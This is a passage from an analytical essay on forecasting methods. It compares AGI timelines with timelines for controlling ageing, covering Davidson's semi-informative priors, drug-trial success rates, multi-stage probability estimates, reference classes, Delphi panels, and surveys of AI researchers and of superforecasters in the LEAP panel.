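The trouble comes from assuming that every value of p is equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of work. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that it also implies the researchers of 1956 had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. If the forecaster counts months instead of years, the chance rises to 99%, although nothing about the research has changed.

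Davidson, who wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy, lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, then on his preferred settings the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, is

m / (N + n + m − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. With a larger N, past failures matter less, because a forecaster who expected the work to take centuries learns little from 70 years without success. Applying the formula to both milestones shows how much a larger N reduces the effect of the starting year.

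| Chance within 20 years of 2026 | First-trial probability 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, from 1956 | 22% | 10.6% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Control of ageing, from 1903 | 14% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Control of ageing, from 2004 | 47% | 14.2% | 5.9% | 1.9% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's central value for AGI, the starting year still determines the order of the two milestones, but the differences are too small to matter. The forecast now depends mostly on the first-trial probability. A forecaster who assigned 1/100 to AGI and 1/1,000 to ageing would find AGI about six times as likely as the ageing milestone within 20 years, whichever starting year they used.

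Davidson chose his range for AGI, 1/1,000 to 1/100, by looking at four kinds of past case. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then adjusts for the failed projects missing from the list. His cautious reading is a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. The other three comparisons are weaker:

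- Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that the figure for AGI should be below 1/130.
- Scientists were pursuing about ten transformative technologies in 2020, and Davidson expected fewer than one success every 20 years, which puts a ceiling of about 1/100 on the chance for each.
- Mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a chance of about 1/170 a year. These are the best data of the four, but a conjecture has little in common with AGI.

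He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and thinks others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

He also measured effort in units other than years. With a first-trial probability based on 1/300 a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted growth in the total work done by AI researchers, and 15% when he counted growth in the computing power used to train AI. The last two are higher because he expected both to grow quickly, which would put more attempts in the years to 2036 than counting calendar years would. After combining these versions and allowing for a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

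Another reason to reject Laplace's rule is that its optimistic starting assumption leads to a more pessimistic forecast once we allow that AGI may be impossible. In the comments on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson considers someone who in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise followed Laplace. The rule assumes that AGI is easy if it is possible, which would make so many years of failure very surprising. By 2020 this person would therefore be over 90% sure that AGI is impossible, and would give it a 1.6% chance of arriving by 2036. Had they started with a first-trial probability of 1/100, they would be only 29% sure that it is impossible, and would give it a 6.3% chance by 2036.

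A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the model, objects that research has no clear "first trial" and so no sensible probability for one. Davidson argues that the model doesn't need trials to be real. The formula describes a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take, and a forecaster can judge that distribution directly, such as by asking whether a 25% chance of AGI in the first century seems right.

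The more serious limitation, which Davidson imposed on purpose, is that his model uses the fact that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020 but ignores how good AI was by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, four times Davidson's figure. The definitions differ somewhat, but most of the gap must come from what the experts believe about AI itself, including the progress since 2021. A reader of Davidson's post suggested using the same prior for "longevity escape velocity", and was told in reply that the framework isn't limited to AGI. Forecasters of ageing treatments have no comparable progress to consider, so they have much less reason to move away from the prior.

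### How often new medicines succeed, and how long they take

Medical forecasters can draw on thousands of finished attempts, which AGI forecasters lack. A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in more patients before a regulator decides whether to approve it.

Estimates of the share of drugs that get from phase 1 to approval vary by source. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, found a rate of 13.8%, using 406,038 records of trials from 2000 to 2015 that covered more than 21,000 compounds. The industry association BIO (2021) gives 7.9% for 2011 to 2020, from 9,704 development programmes. BIO's previous edition gave 9.6% for 2006 to 2015. The newest figure, in Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates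 Falling?* (2024), is 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, from 10,954 programmes.

The last three figures suggest a decline, but they all come from one commercial database, so they don't confirm one another. Part of their difference from the 13.8% comes from method. Wong and colleagues followed each drug through its trials and filled in phases missing from the records, while BIO multiplied the success rates of the separate phases. Early copies of the paper by Wong and colleagues are unreliable for the rates of each phase, because a spreadsheet error put wrong numbers in two tables (Wong, Siah and Lo, *Corrigendum*, 2018). Failure rates have long been high. *Need for NAMs*, a review that argues for alternatives to current testing methods, gathered 60 estimates of the failure rate for periods between 1963 and 2017, and only one is below 70%.

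BIO found that successful drugs take an average of 10.5 years to get from phase 1 to approval. The full path from discovery is much longer. In *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues studied treatments whose benefits had been reported in very widely cited studies. The median time from a treatment's first description to the first such study was 24 years, and the middle half of cases took between 14 and 44 years.

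That figure leaves out every discovery that never led to a treatment. In an earlier study, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed up 101 laboratory findings, published between 1979 and 1983, that their discoverers had claimed held clear promise for treatment. About 20 years later, five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was in wide use.

Suppose a company starts phase 1 trials of a treatment for ageing in January 2027. At BIO's rates, the treatment has a 52% chance of reaching phase 2, a 15% chance of reaching phase 3, and a 7.9% chance of approval, which would come around mid-2037. Phase 2 is the hardest stage, since 71% of drugs that enter it go no further.

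Suppose ten companies each start trials of a different treatment, and the results are independent. At BIO's rate, the chance that all ten fail is 0.921¹⁰, or 44%, so the chance of at least one approval is 56%. That chance would be 50% at Citeline's rate and 77% at the rate Wong and colleagues found. Reaching a 90% chance at BIO's rate would take 28 candidates.

Assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one approval if the ten treatments rely on the same theory of ageing. Suppose the theory has a 50% chance of being right, each treatment has a 15.8% chance of approval if it is right, and all of them fail if it is wrong. Each treatment still has a 7.9% chance overall, but the chance of at least one approval falls from 56% to 41%. Adding more treatments based on the same theory could not raise it above 50%. Someone who wants the first success to come sooner should therefore prefer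 treatments based on different theories.

There are also reasons to think 7.9% is too high for ageing. In BIO's earlier edition, success rates were below average for chronic diseases that affect many people, and above average for rare diseases and for trials that selected patients by a biological marker. Ageing is chronic and affects everyone, and researchers have no agreed marker for it. Better drug design may not help much in phase 2, the hardest stage, since *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that drugs from AI companies do unusually well in phase 1 but only about as well as others in phase 2.

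One approved drug would also fall far short of LEV. De Grey divides the damage of ageing into seven kinds. Suppose his first-generation therapy needed an approved treatment for each kind, and each had ten independent candidates. Each kind would then have a 56% chance of yielding an approved treatment in one round of trials, and the chance of getting all seven would be 0.56⁷, or under 2%. With 28 candidates for each kind, it would be 48%. These numbers assume that success against one kind of damage has no effect on the others. In practice, a first success would attract money and show regulators how to test the next treatment, so the chance of getting all seven would be higher than these estimates.

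### A chain of steps to 0.4%

The same question arises for one of the lowest published estimates for AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance below 1% that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges gave estimates from about 10% to 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both thought AGI was likely in the long run.

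They divided the path into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, given that the earlier ones succeed. They later did the same for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
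| Regulation does not cause too much delay | 70% | 90% |
| AI-related caution does not cause too much delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not cause too much delay | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not cause too much delay | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not cause too much delay | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Removing all five possible causes of delay raises the 2043 figure only to about 1%. The lowest individual probability, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected computers to improve at most 100-fold within 15 years, so AI would have to use much less computation than a brain does.

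Multiplying conditional chances is mathematically correct, but the chances are hard to estimate because each one must take full account of what the earlier successes would imply about the world. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be generally fast, in which case each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, or slow, in which case each has a 20% chance. The average chance for a step is 57.5%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%. The true chance that all ten succeed is 30%, nearly all of it from the fast case. Anyone who saw nine steps succeed would be almost certain that progress was fast, and would give the tenth about a 95% chance.

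Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention a famous case of this mistake. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by treating the race as six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has already won five stages has a better than 50% chance of winning the sixth.

Critics made this objection and others in the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. One pointed out that low running costs and large-scale chip production tend to occur together. Another thought that a severe depression should be much less likely than usual when AI is already doing a fifth of all work. This critic also noted that the chain counts only the ways events might slow AI progress, although a conflict over Taiwan could also speed it up.

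In the longest criticism, a commenter named Paul argues that many of the steps are not separate requirements, since very good algorithms can make up for expensive chips and a sufficiently capable AI could work with today's robots. He compares the chain to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above its average by requiring all five to be above theirs, which gives 3% when the right answer is 50%. He also rejects the comparison with the brain because it implies that matching human vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone had used, yet AI already matched people on many visual tasks.

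Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their probabilities were already conditional. They would have put the growth of chip production far below 46% without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. The 70% for war is the probability that war doesn't delay AI past 2043, which includes cases where a war happens but does little harm. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover most routes, and that their 41% for 2100 shows that a chain of steps can produce a high probability. They were also willing to reduce their estimate of the brain's computation, which would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points but leave the final figure below 1%.

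They answer the charge of bad arithmetic but not the objection about trade-offs. If good algorithms reduce the need for better robots and more chips, no single percentage for "cheap, capable robots" can be right, because how good the robots need to be depends on how the other steps turned out. The 41% doesn't settle the matter either, because nearly every step in that column has a chance of 85% or more, which leaves little room for this kind of error.

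Both sides agreed that their main disagreement was over how much AI would speed up its own development. Sanders argued that automating half the work of OpenAI's 400 employees would only let them do the work of 800, and that AI companies could already hire more clever people if they were willing to pay for them. METR found a recent speed-up of about that size at Anthropic. Sanders thought such a change would not matter much, but if the pace doubled and stayed there until 2043, the remaining 17 years would bring 34 years of progress at the old rate, and the chain's own figures rise steeply with more time.

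*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, where someone makes almost anything look likely by listing many routes to it and adding up slightly inflated chances for each. Seven routes to LEV at 10% each don't make it 70% likely if they all depend on the same uncertain biology.

### The reference-class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It matters little to a railway planner, because most sensible classes of railway project have similar overruns. But for AGI and for the first treatment that substantially slows or repairs ageing (which LEV would require), sensible classes give dates decades apart.

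| Milestone | Reference class | Base rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Ambitious goals that scientific fields have achieved | 75 years, counted from 1956 | 2031 |
| AGI | Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1 in 130 a year | 2116 or later |
| First ageing treatment | Medical treatments with well-known evidence of benefit | 24 years, counted from 2015 | 2039 |
| First ageing treatment | Attempts to control ageing since 1903 | No success in 123 years (Laplace's rule) | 2150 |

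The second row uses Davidson's ceiling of 1/130 as a constant yearly chance. The count for the third row starts in 2015 because researchers described the first senolytics that year, which are drugs that kill worn-out cells that accumulate with age.

A forecaster who uses the first and last rows concludes that AGI will come more than a century before the ageing treatment, while one who uses the second and third concludes that the treatment will come at least 77 years before AGI. Both calculations are correct, and there are good reasons for either choice of rows. AGI is a goal that a well-funded field is pursuing, and it would also transform work and society. Senolytics are a medical treatment under development and also the latest of many attempts to control ageing.

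Some choices are still worse than others. The first and third rows include only successes, so their dates assume that the work will succeed. The third row gives senolytics a 50% chance by 2039, but if they are like the 101 promising laboratory findings, they have about a 5% chance of leading to a licensed treatment within 20 years of discovery. The dates in both rows should also be somewhat later, because neither row accounts for the time that has already passed without success. For the second row, Davidson counted only two transformations in history, so one more or one fewer would change the rate by half.

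Sarma and colleagues observe that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts, so forecasters can't check which reference class has worked best. Davidson uses several classes and weights each by its relevance. This prevents one convenient comparison from deciding the result, but forecasters still have to judge the weights. For example, a forecaster needs to know some biology to say whether senolytics are more like an ordinary new drug or more like the failed elixirs of the last century, and so has to rely on the inside view.

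## Pooling the judgement of experts

Choosing between reference classes requires knowing how a technology works, so the natural next step is to ask experts. They may know of evidence that no published series contains, such as an abandoned experiment or an unreleased model. They can also give an answer when the other methods are little help. No existing trend leads to longevity escape velocity (LEV), and base-rate estimates for the first ageing treatment range from 2039 to 2150, but a biologist can still judge how hard the remaining problems look.

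In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) pointed out that governments plan schools, cities and weapons decades ahead, and so already act on somebody's intuition about the future. They argued that gathering this intuition systematically, from people who know the field, is better than relying on casual guesses.

Pooling many experts' forecasts can improve on a single one because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Pooling can't remove an error that most of the experts share, and people who trained together and read the same papers probably share some errors.

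### RAND's Delphi study

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran their study in 1963 and 1964 for RAND, a research organisation that advised the American government on defence. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. In a face-to-face meeting, people may follow the most eloquent or senior person, and they dislike giving up a view they have defended in public. Anonymous questionnaires reduce both problems.

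The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and another seven were RAND consultants. The outsiders included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Gordon and Helmer sent each panel four questionnaires, about two months apart, and received an average of 14.5 responses per panel in each round.

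On the science panel, the four rounds went as follows:

1. Panellists named inventions that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, which produced a list of 49.
2. For each invention, they divided their probability among a series of periods. Gordon and Helmer used this to work out the year by which each person gave it a 50% chance.
3. Gordon and Helmer announced the ten items on which the panel broadly agreed, and invited objections. They picked 17 of the others for new estimates, and asked anyone whose date fell outside the main range to explain why.
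4. They passed on the minority's reasons for the items still in dispute, and asked for dates once more.

When a panel estimated a date for an item more than once, the range covering the middle half of its answers typically shrank to 62.5% of its original width. The ranges shrank to 60% for the science panel and 73% for the automation panel.

Two of the items resemble artificial general intelligence (AGI) and radical life extension. The automation panel estimated when a machine would be able to answer a standard IQ test printed in English and score above 150. Its median answer was 1990, and the middle half of its answers ran from 1984 to 2000. The science panel estimated when chemical control of ageing would lengthen life by 50 years. Its median answer fell somewhere between 2020 and 2100, at least 30 years after the automation panel's median.

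In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) gave his own forecast for the year 2000, which was more hopeful about ageing. He thought it "very probable" that highly intelligent machines would be working alongside scientists and engineers by then, and he gave control of ageing "a good chance".

Neither happened by 2000. Today's AI models can read an IQ test, including the diagrams, but whether one has really scored above 150 depends on which test counts and whether the model saw the questions in training. Even if today's models qualify, the machine arrived more than 30 years after the panel's median date. Gordon and Helmer found that panellists typically placed their 90% date 1.8 times as far ahead as their 50% date. At that ratio, the panel would have been 90% sure of the machine by about 2011.

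The forecast for ageing has not failed yet. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, looked back at the study for RAND and noted that people still could not control ageing, but a median as late as 2100 would allow plenty of time. The panel may still prove right about the order, despite being so wrong about the machine. However, the panel was not really expert on ageing. Gordon and Helmer's list of the 82 respondents by profession includes 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists and 14 mathematicians and logicians, but has no category for biologists or doctors.

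### Why convergence is not accuracy

A narrow range of answers shows only that the panellists agree with one another. The table gives the final forecasts for five items.

| Item | Median | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide system of communications satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Working by 1969 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No commercial power station yet |
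| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |

The space panel could agree on satellites because it knew the launch timetable. For the other four items, about three-quarters of the panellists expected success by 2000, and they were wrong about all four. These five items are not a representative sample of the study's forecasts, but they show that experts can agree closely on a date and still be wrong by decades.

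The Delphi method encourages agreement. Panellists whose dates lie outside the main range have to write an explanation, which they can avoid by moving inside it. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that Delphi replaces the pressure of a meeting with a "milder form of anonymous social pressure". Their study could not separate the effects of social pressure from those of persuasive reasoning, so they listed these effects as a subject for further research.

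Answers can also converge because the question has changed. The IQ item began as a question about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with a question about a machine passing an IQ test, and the middle half of the answers then ran from 1985 to 2025. After they explained that only the machine's answers mattered, not whether it truly understood, the range narrowed to 1984–2000. They presented this as an example of clearer wording helping a panel agree. But the new milestone was also much easier to reach, since a machine could pass an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth.

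Another item concerned the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities. The median forecast moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Before the last round, the panel read the minority's reasons for expecting a longer wait: research had barely begun, and the public would object. The median then moved 17 years earlier, the opposite of what those arguments supported. The change may be due to new wording or to different people answering, since nearly half of the science panel's participants answered only one of its four questionnaires.

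Experts can also do worse than a simple trend, as the population panel did. Its forecast was well below the one Gordon and Helmer got by extending past growth. The panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and about 8 billion in 2100, a figure the world reached in 2022. The panellists expected birth control to slow growth, and it did, but later than they thought.

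Critics objected at the time that medians and quartiles hide the unusual forecaster who turns out to be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that Delphi gives dissenters a chance to persuade the others, but admitted they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons, even if that meant another round. Those reasons are arguably more useful than the final median, because a reader can check later whether the reasons were right.

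### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask each person only once. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sends its surveys to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It asks some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labour, which it defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

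| Survey year | Respondents | Response rate | Median date for HLMI | Median date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The newest of these answers date from 2023, so they don't reflect the progress in AI since then. The median for HLMI hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, soon after the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT was important news, but a shift that large suggests many researchers were not very confident in their earlier dates. The low response rates are another weakness, because people with strong views about the future of AI may have been more willing to answer.

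The gap between HLMI and full automation is harder to explain. HLMI covers every task, and an occupation is a set of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet researchers placed it 69 to 104 years later in all three surveys. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the gap must come from the questions themselves rather than from differences between respondents.

One possible cause is that, before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered several specific jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has only pictured "every task" in the abstract. If so, we can't tell from the survey whether the later date reflects more careful thought or too much attention to a single difficult case.

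Forecasts also depend on how a survey asks about time. AI Impacts uses two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In the fixed-years framing, they give the chance that it will happen within a stated number of years. Researchers' answers tend to imply later dates in the fixed-years framing, though a consistent forecaster would describe the same distribution in both. AI Impacts combines the results, which avoids relying on one framing but does not show which is closer to what respondents believe.

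Adamczewski notes that reports of the surveys mention the HLMI date far more often than the later date for full automation. He treats both questions as attempts to measure the same thing and merges the answers. In the merged results, the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. But few experts hold the moderate view that the pooled curve suggests. For 2048, a quarter of them put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

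Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, also asked about nearer milestones. The pooled answers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new work. We will learn fairly soon whether the researchers were too cautious or too bold about these nearer dates. That would be only modest evidence about their dates for HLMI, because people who forecast the next few years well can still be poor judges of the next few decades.

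### A standing panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly. It includes more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies, as well as 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the superforecasters had scored in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Their skill lasted for several years, but the questions were about geopolitics and had answers within a short time, so success at them does not show that someone can predict when AGI will arrive.

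In the survey of April and May 2026, the superforecasters and the experts both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it comes by then, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. This near agreement is somewhat reassuring, because superforecasters have less reason than AI researchers to exaggerate the importance of AI. But the two estimates are not independent, because the superforecasters probably read much of the same evidence and may give weight to what the experts think.

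A standing panel can also show how individuals change their minds. In 2025 and 2026, LEAP asked its members to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, new members can't have caused the rise.

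In the same survey, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, already close to that forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030, while the superforecasters expected it in 2028.

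The horizon would have to double about 1.4 more times to go from 3.1 hours to eight. That would take less than six months at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, and less than ten months at the older pace of one every seven months. Extending the trend gives a date no later than early 2027, about three years before the experts' median. The forecast for 2026 suggests that the experts were too cautious, though they may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. This doesn't mean that their date for AGI is also too late, since AGI depends on much more than software tasks.

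### The disputed scenario question

LEAP also asked experts about three scenarios for AI in 2030, in which progress is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In its first report, LEAP wrote that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows that the survey had instead asked experts what percentage of LEAP's members would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality.

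An expert's forecast of how many panel members will choose an answer is different from her probability that the answer is correct. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. She should then expect an average of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid", well above her own probability of 23%.

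On the same assumptions about the panel, an expert who answered 23% would think rapid progress only about 4% likely, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% ≈ 23%. The published figure could therefore reflect quite different beliefs, depending on how each expert expected the others to vote.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scored answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer was her average expectation, 36%. Under absolute error, it would have been 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Few people would work this out during a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it, so we can't be sure which question the respondents were answering.

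The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its report and said that the error did not affect its main findings. It defended the question itself, because people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, whereas researchers can score a forecast of how the panel will vote. titotal accepted both points but thought that this was one of the few questions about AI progress in general, and that readers mainly want to know what the experts themselves believe. He suggested asking the experts for their own probability first, then adding a question about the vote that could be scored. That would take little effort and would have avoided the confusion.

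Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected to the choice of scenarios. Respondents had to divide the panel among three scenarios, and even the slow one had robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. An expert who expected slower progress than that had no suitable option. Offering such an ambitious scenario as the slowest may also make the faster ones seem more normal.

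LEAP's question about AGI also depends on a future vote, but the answer is at least a probability, the chance that more than half the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. That probability still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. If members take several years to agree, the forecast date should be later than the date AGI arrives.

### Combining the answers

There are several ways to combine the experts' answers into a single forecast. The median is the middle answer. The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts. A third method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability.

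The table applies all three to five imaginary experts, who give the chance that a milestone will have happened by each date.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Expert B | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Expert C | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Expert D | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Expert E | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| **Median** | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| **Mean** | 17% | 41% | 67% |
| **Mean of log odds** | 4% | 32% | 79% |

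If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2100, all three methods put the median date between 2067 and 2070, but they differ in the tails. The mean gives a 17% chance that the milestone arrives by 2030, most of which comes from expert E, and a 33% chance that it has not arrived by 2100, much of which comes from expert A. The other two methods give about 5% and 20%. Someone preparing for a very early or very late arrival could therefore make different plans depending on the method.

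The median is the hardest for one person to distort. Expert E could raise their estimate from 60% to 99% without changing the median. For the same reason, the median doesn't reflect how confident the minority is, which is a drawback when the minority has better information.

The mean of log odds is the most sensitive to extreme confidence. If expert A lowered the chance for 2030 from 0.1% to one in a million, the pooled figure would fall from 4% to 1%, while the simple mean of the probabilities would hardly change. If A answered zero, the pooled figure would be zero whatever the others thought, so anyone using this method has to decide how to handle answers of 0% and 100%. Its supporters think the sensitivity is right in principle, because it takes about as much evidence to move from 1% to 0.1% as from 90% to 99%.

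The best way to average experts' probabilities depends on why they disagree. If each has a different piece of evidence about the same process, averaging log odds makes sense because evidence multiplies odds. If they hold rival theories and only one can be right, the plain mean of their probabilities is better. For example, suppose half the experts think that repairing damage will defeat ageing and give longevity escape velocity (LEV) a 60% chance by 2060, while the other half think repair can't work and give LEV a chance of nearly zero. A forecaster who can't tell which half is right should say about 30%.

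Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves, which keeps the wide tails that a mean produces. Adamczewski took the median at each date, though he was unsure that this was the best method. The figures from the two analyses therefore differ partly because they combined the answers differently and partly because Adamczewski merged the two questions.

### Researchers on ageing

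No method of combining answers helps if the experts are estimating different things, and researchers on ageing disagree about what ageing is. In *Lack of consensus on an aging biology paradigm?* (2020), Alan Cohen and colleagues report a survey of the 71 participants in a symposium on ageing. The 37 who replied disagreed on the most basic questions in the field and agreed on little except that ageing involves many processes.

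In *Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging* (2024), Vadim Gladyshev and colleagues found similar disagreement in a larger group, using 103 responses from a 2022 conference on ageing. No view won a majority on what ageing is, what causes it or when it begins. Some respondents thought it began before conception, and others in a person's twenties.

Both surveys covered only people who attended a particular meeting and chose to reply, so the exact percentages mean little. The disagreement still weakens the main argument for consulting experts, which is that they understand the mechanism. We can define LEV from death rates alone, but a forecast of when it will arrive depends on what ageing is. A researcher who sees ageing as a build-up of damage can count the kinds of damage that still need a treatment. One who sees it as a programme the body runs would look for ways to switch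 it off, and might expect either one decisive discovery or none.

There is no established survey of ageing researchers on when LEV, or the first treatment to slow ageing substantially, will arrive, although De Grey argued in 2004 that biogerontologists have a duty to discuss time frames in public. AI researchers have answered similar questions about their own field for a decade, in surveys such as the AI Impacts series.

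Researchers have some reason to be careful, because a public forecast can change what it predicts. Gordon and Helmer considered this problem after one of their panellists raised it. Suppose that control of ageing has a 20% chance of arriving by some date if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a forecast of x attracts enough money to raise the chance to 20% + x/2. A forecast of 20% would then be too low, because it would raise the chance to 30%, while a forecast of 40% would raise it to 40% and be correct. To find the correct forecast, the experts would have to know how funders will react, and those who want more money for their field would be tempted to name an optimistic date.

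Most of the quoted dates for LEV therefore come from individual advocates such as de Grey, volunteers on forecasting sites, and polls of enthusiasts who chose to take part.

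## What a poll of enthusiasts is worth

Suppose a longevity society asks its 20,000 members when longevity escape velocity (LEV) will arrive. Five hundred reply, and half of them expect it by 2040. We should doubt that date for four reasons. People who expect LEV soon are more likely to join such a society. The most hopeful members may be the most likely to reply. Many may have taken their date from the same book or speaker. They may also favor an early date because forecasting one would attract money to their field, or because they hope to live to benefit from LEV.

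A higher response rate would reduce only the bias caused by differences between members who reply and members who don't. Even if all 20,000 replied, they would still be people who had chosen to join, had read much the same things and hoped for the same result.

### Who joins the field

People who start out optimistic about AI are more likely to make it their career. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concludes that AI researchers therefore expect human-level AI too soon, probably by decades, and that the bias is stronger among those who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

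Published predictions fit this idea. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 and concluded that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that conclusion to a misread spreadsheet. The column they took to identify experts apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Five forecasters, including the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field.

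| Forecasters | Share who predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Share who predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. We also can't tell from them why AGI researchers gave earlier dates. Optimists may have chosen to work on AGI, or AGI researchers may have learned something that others don't know.

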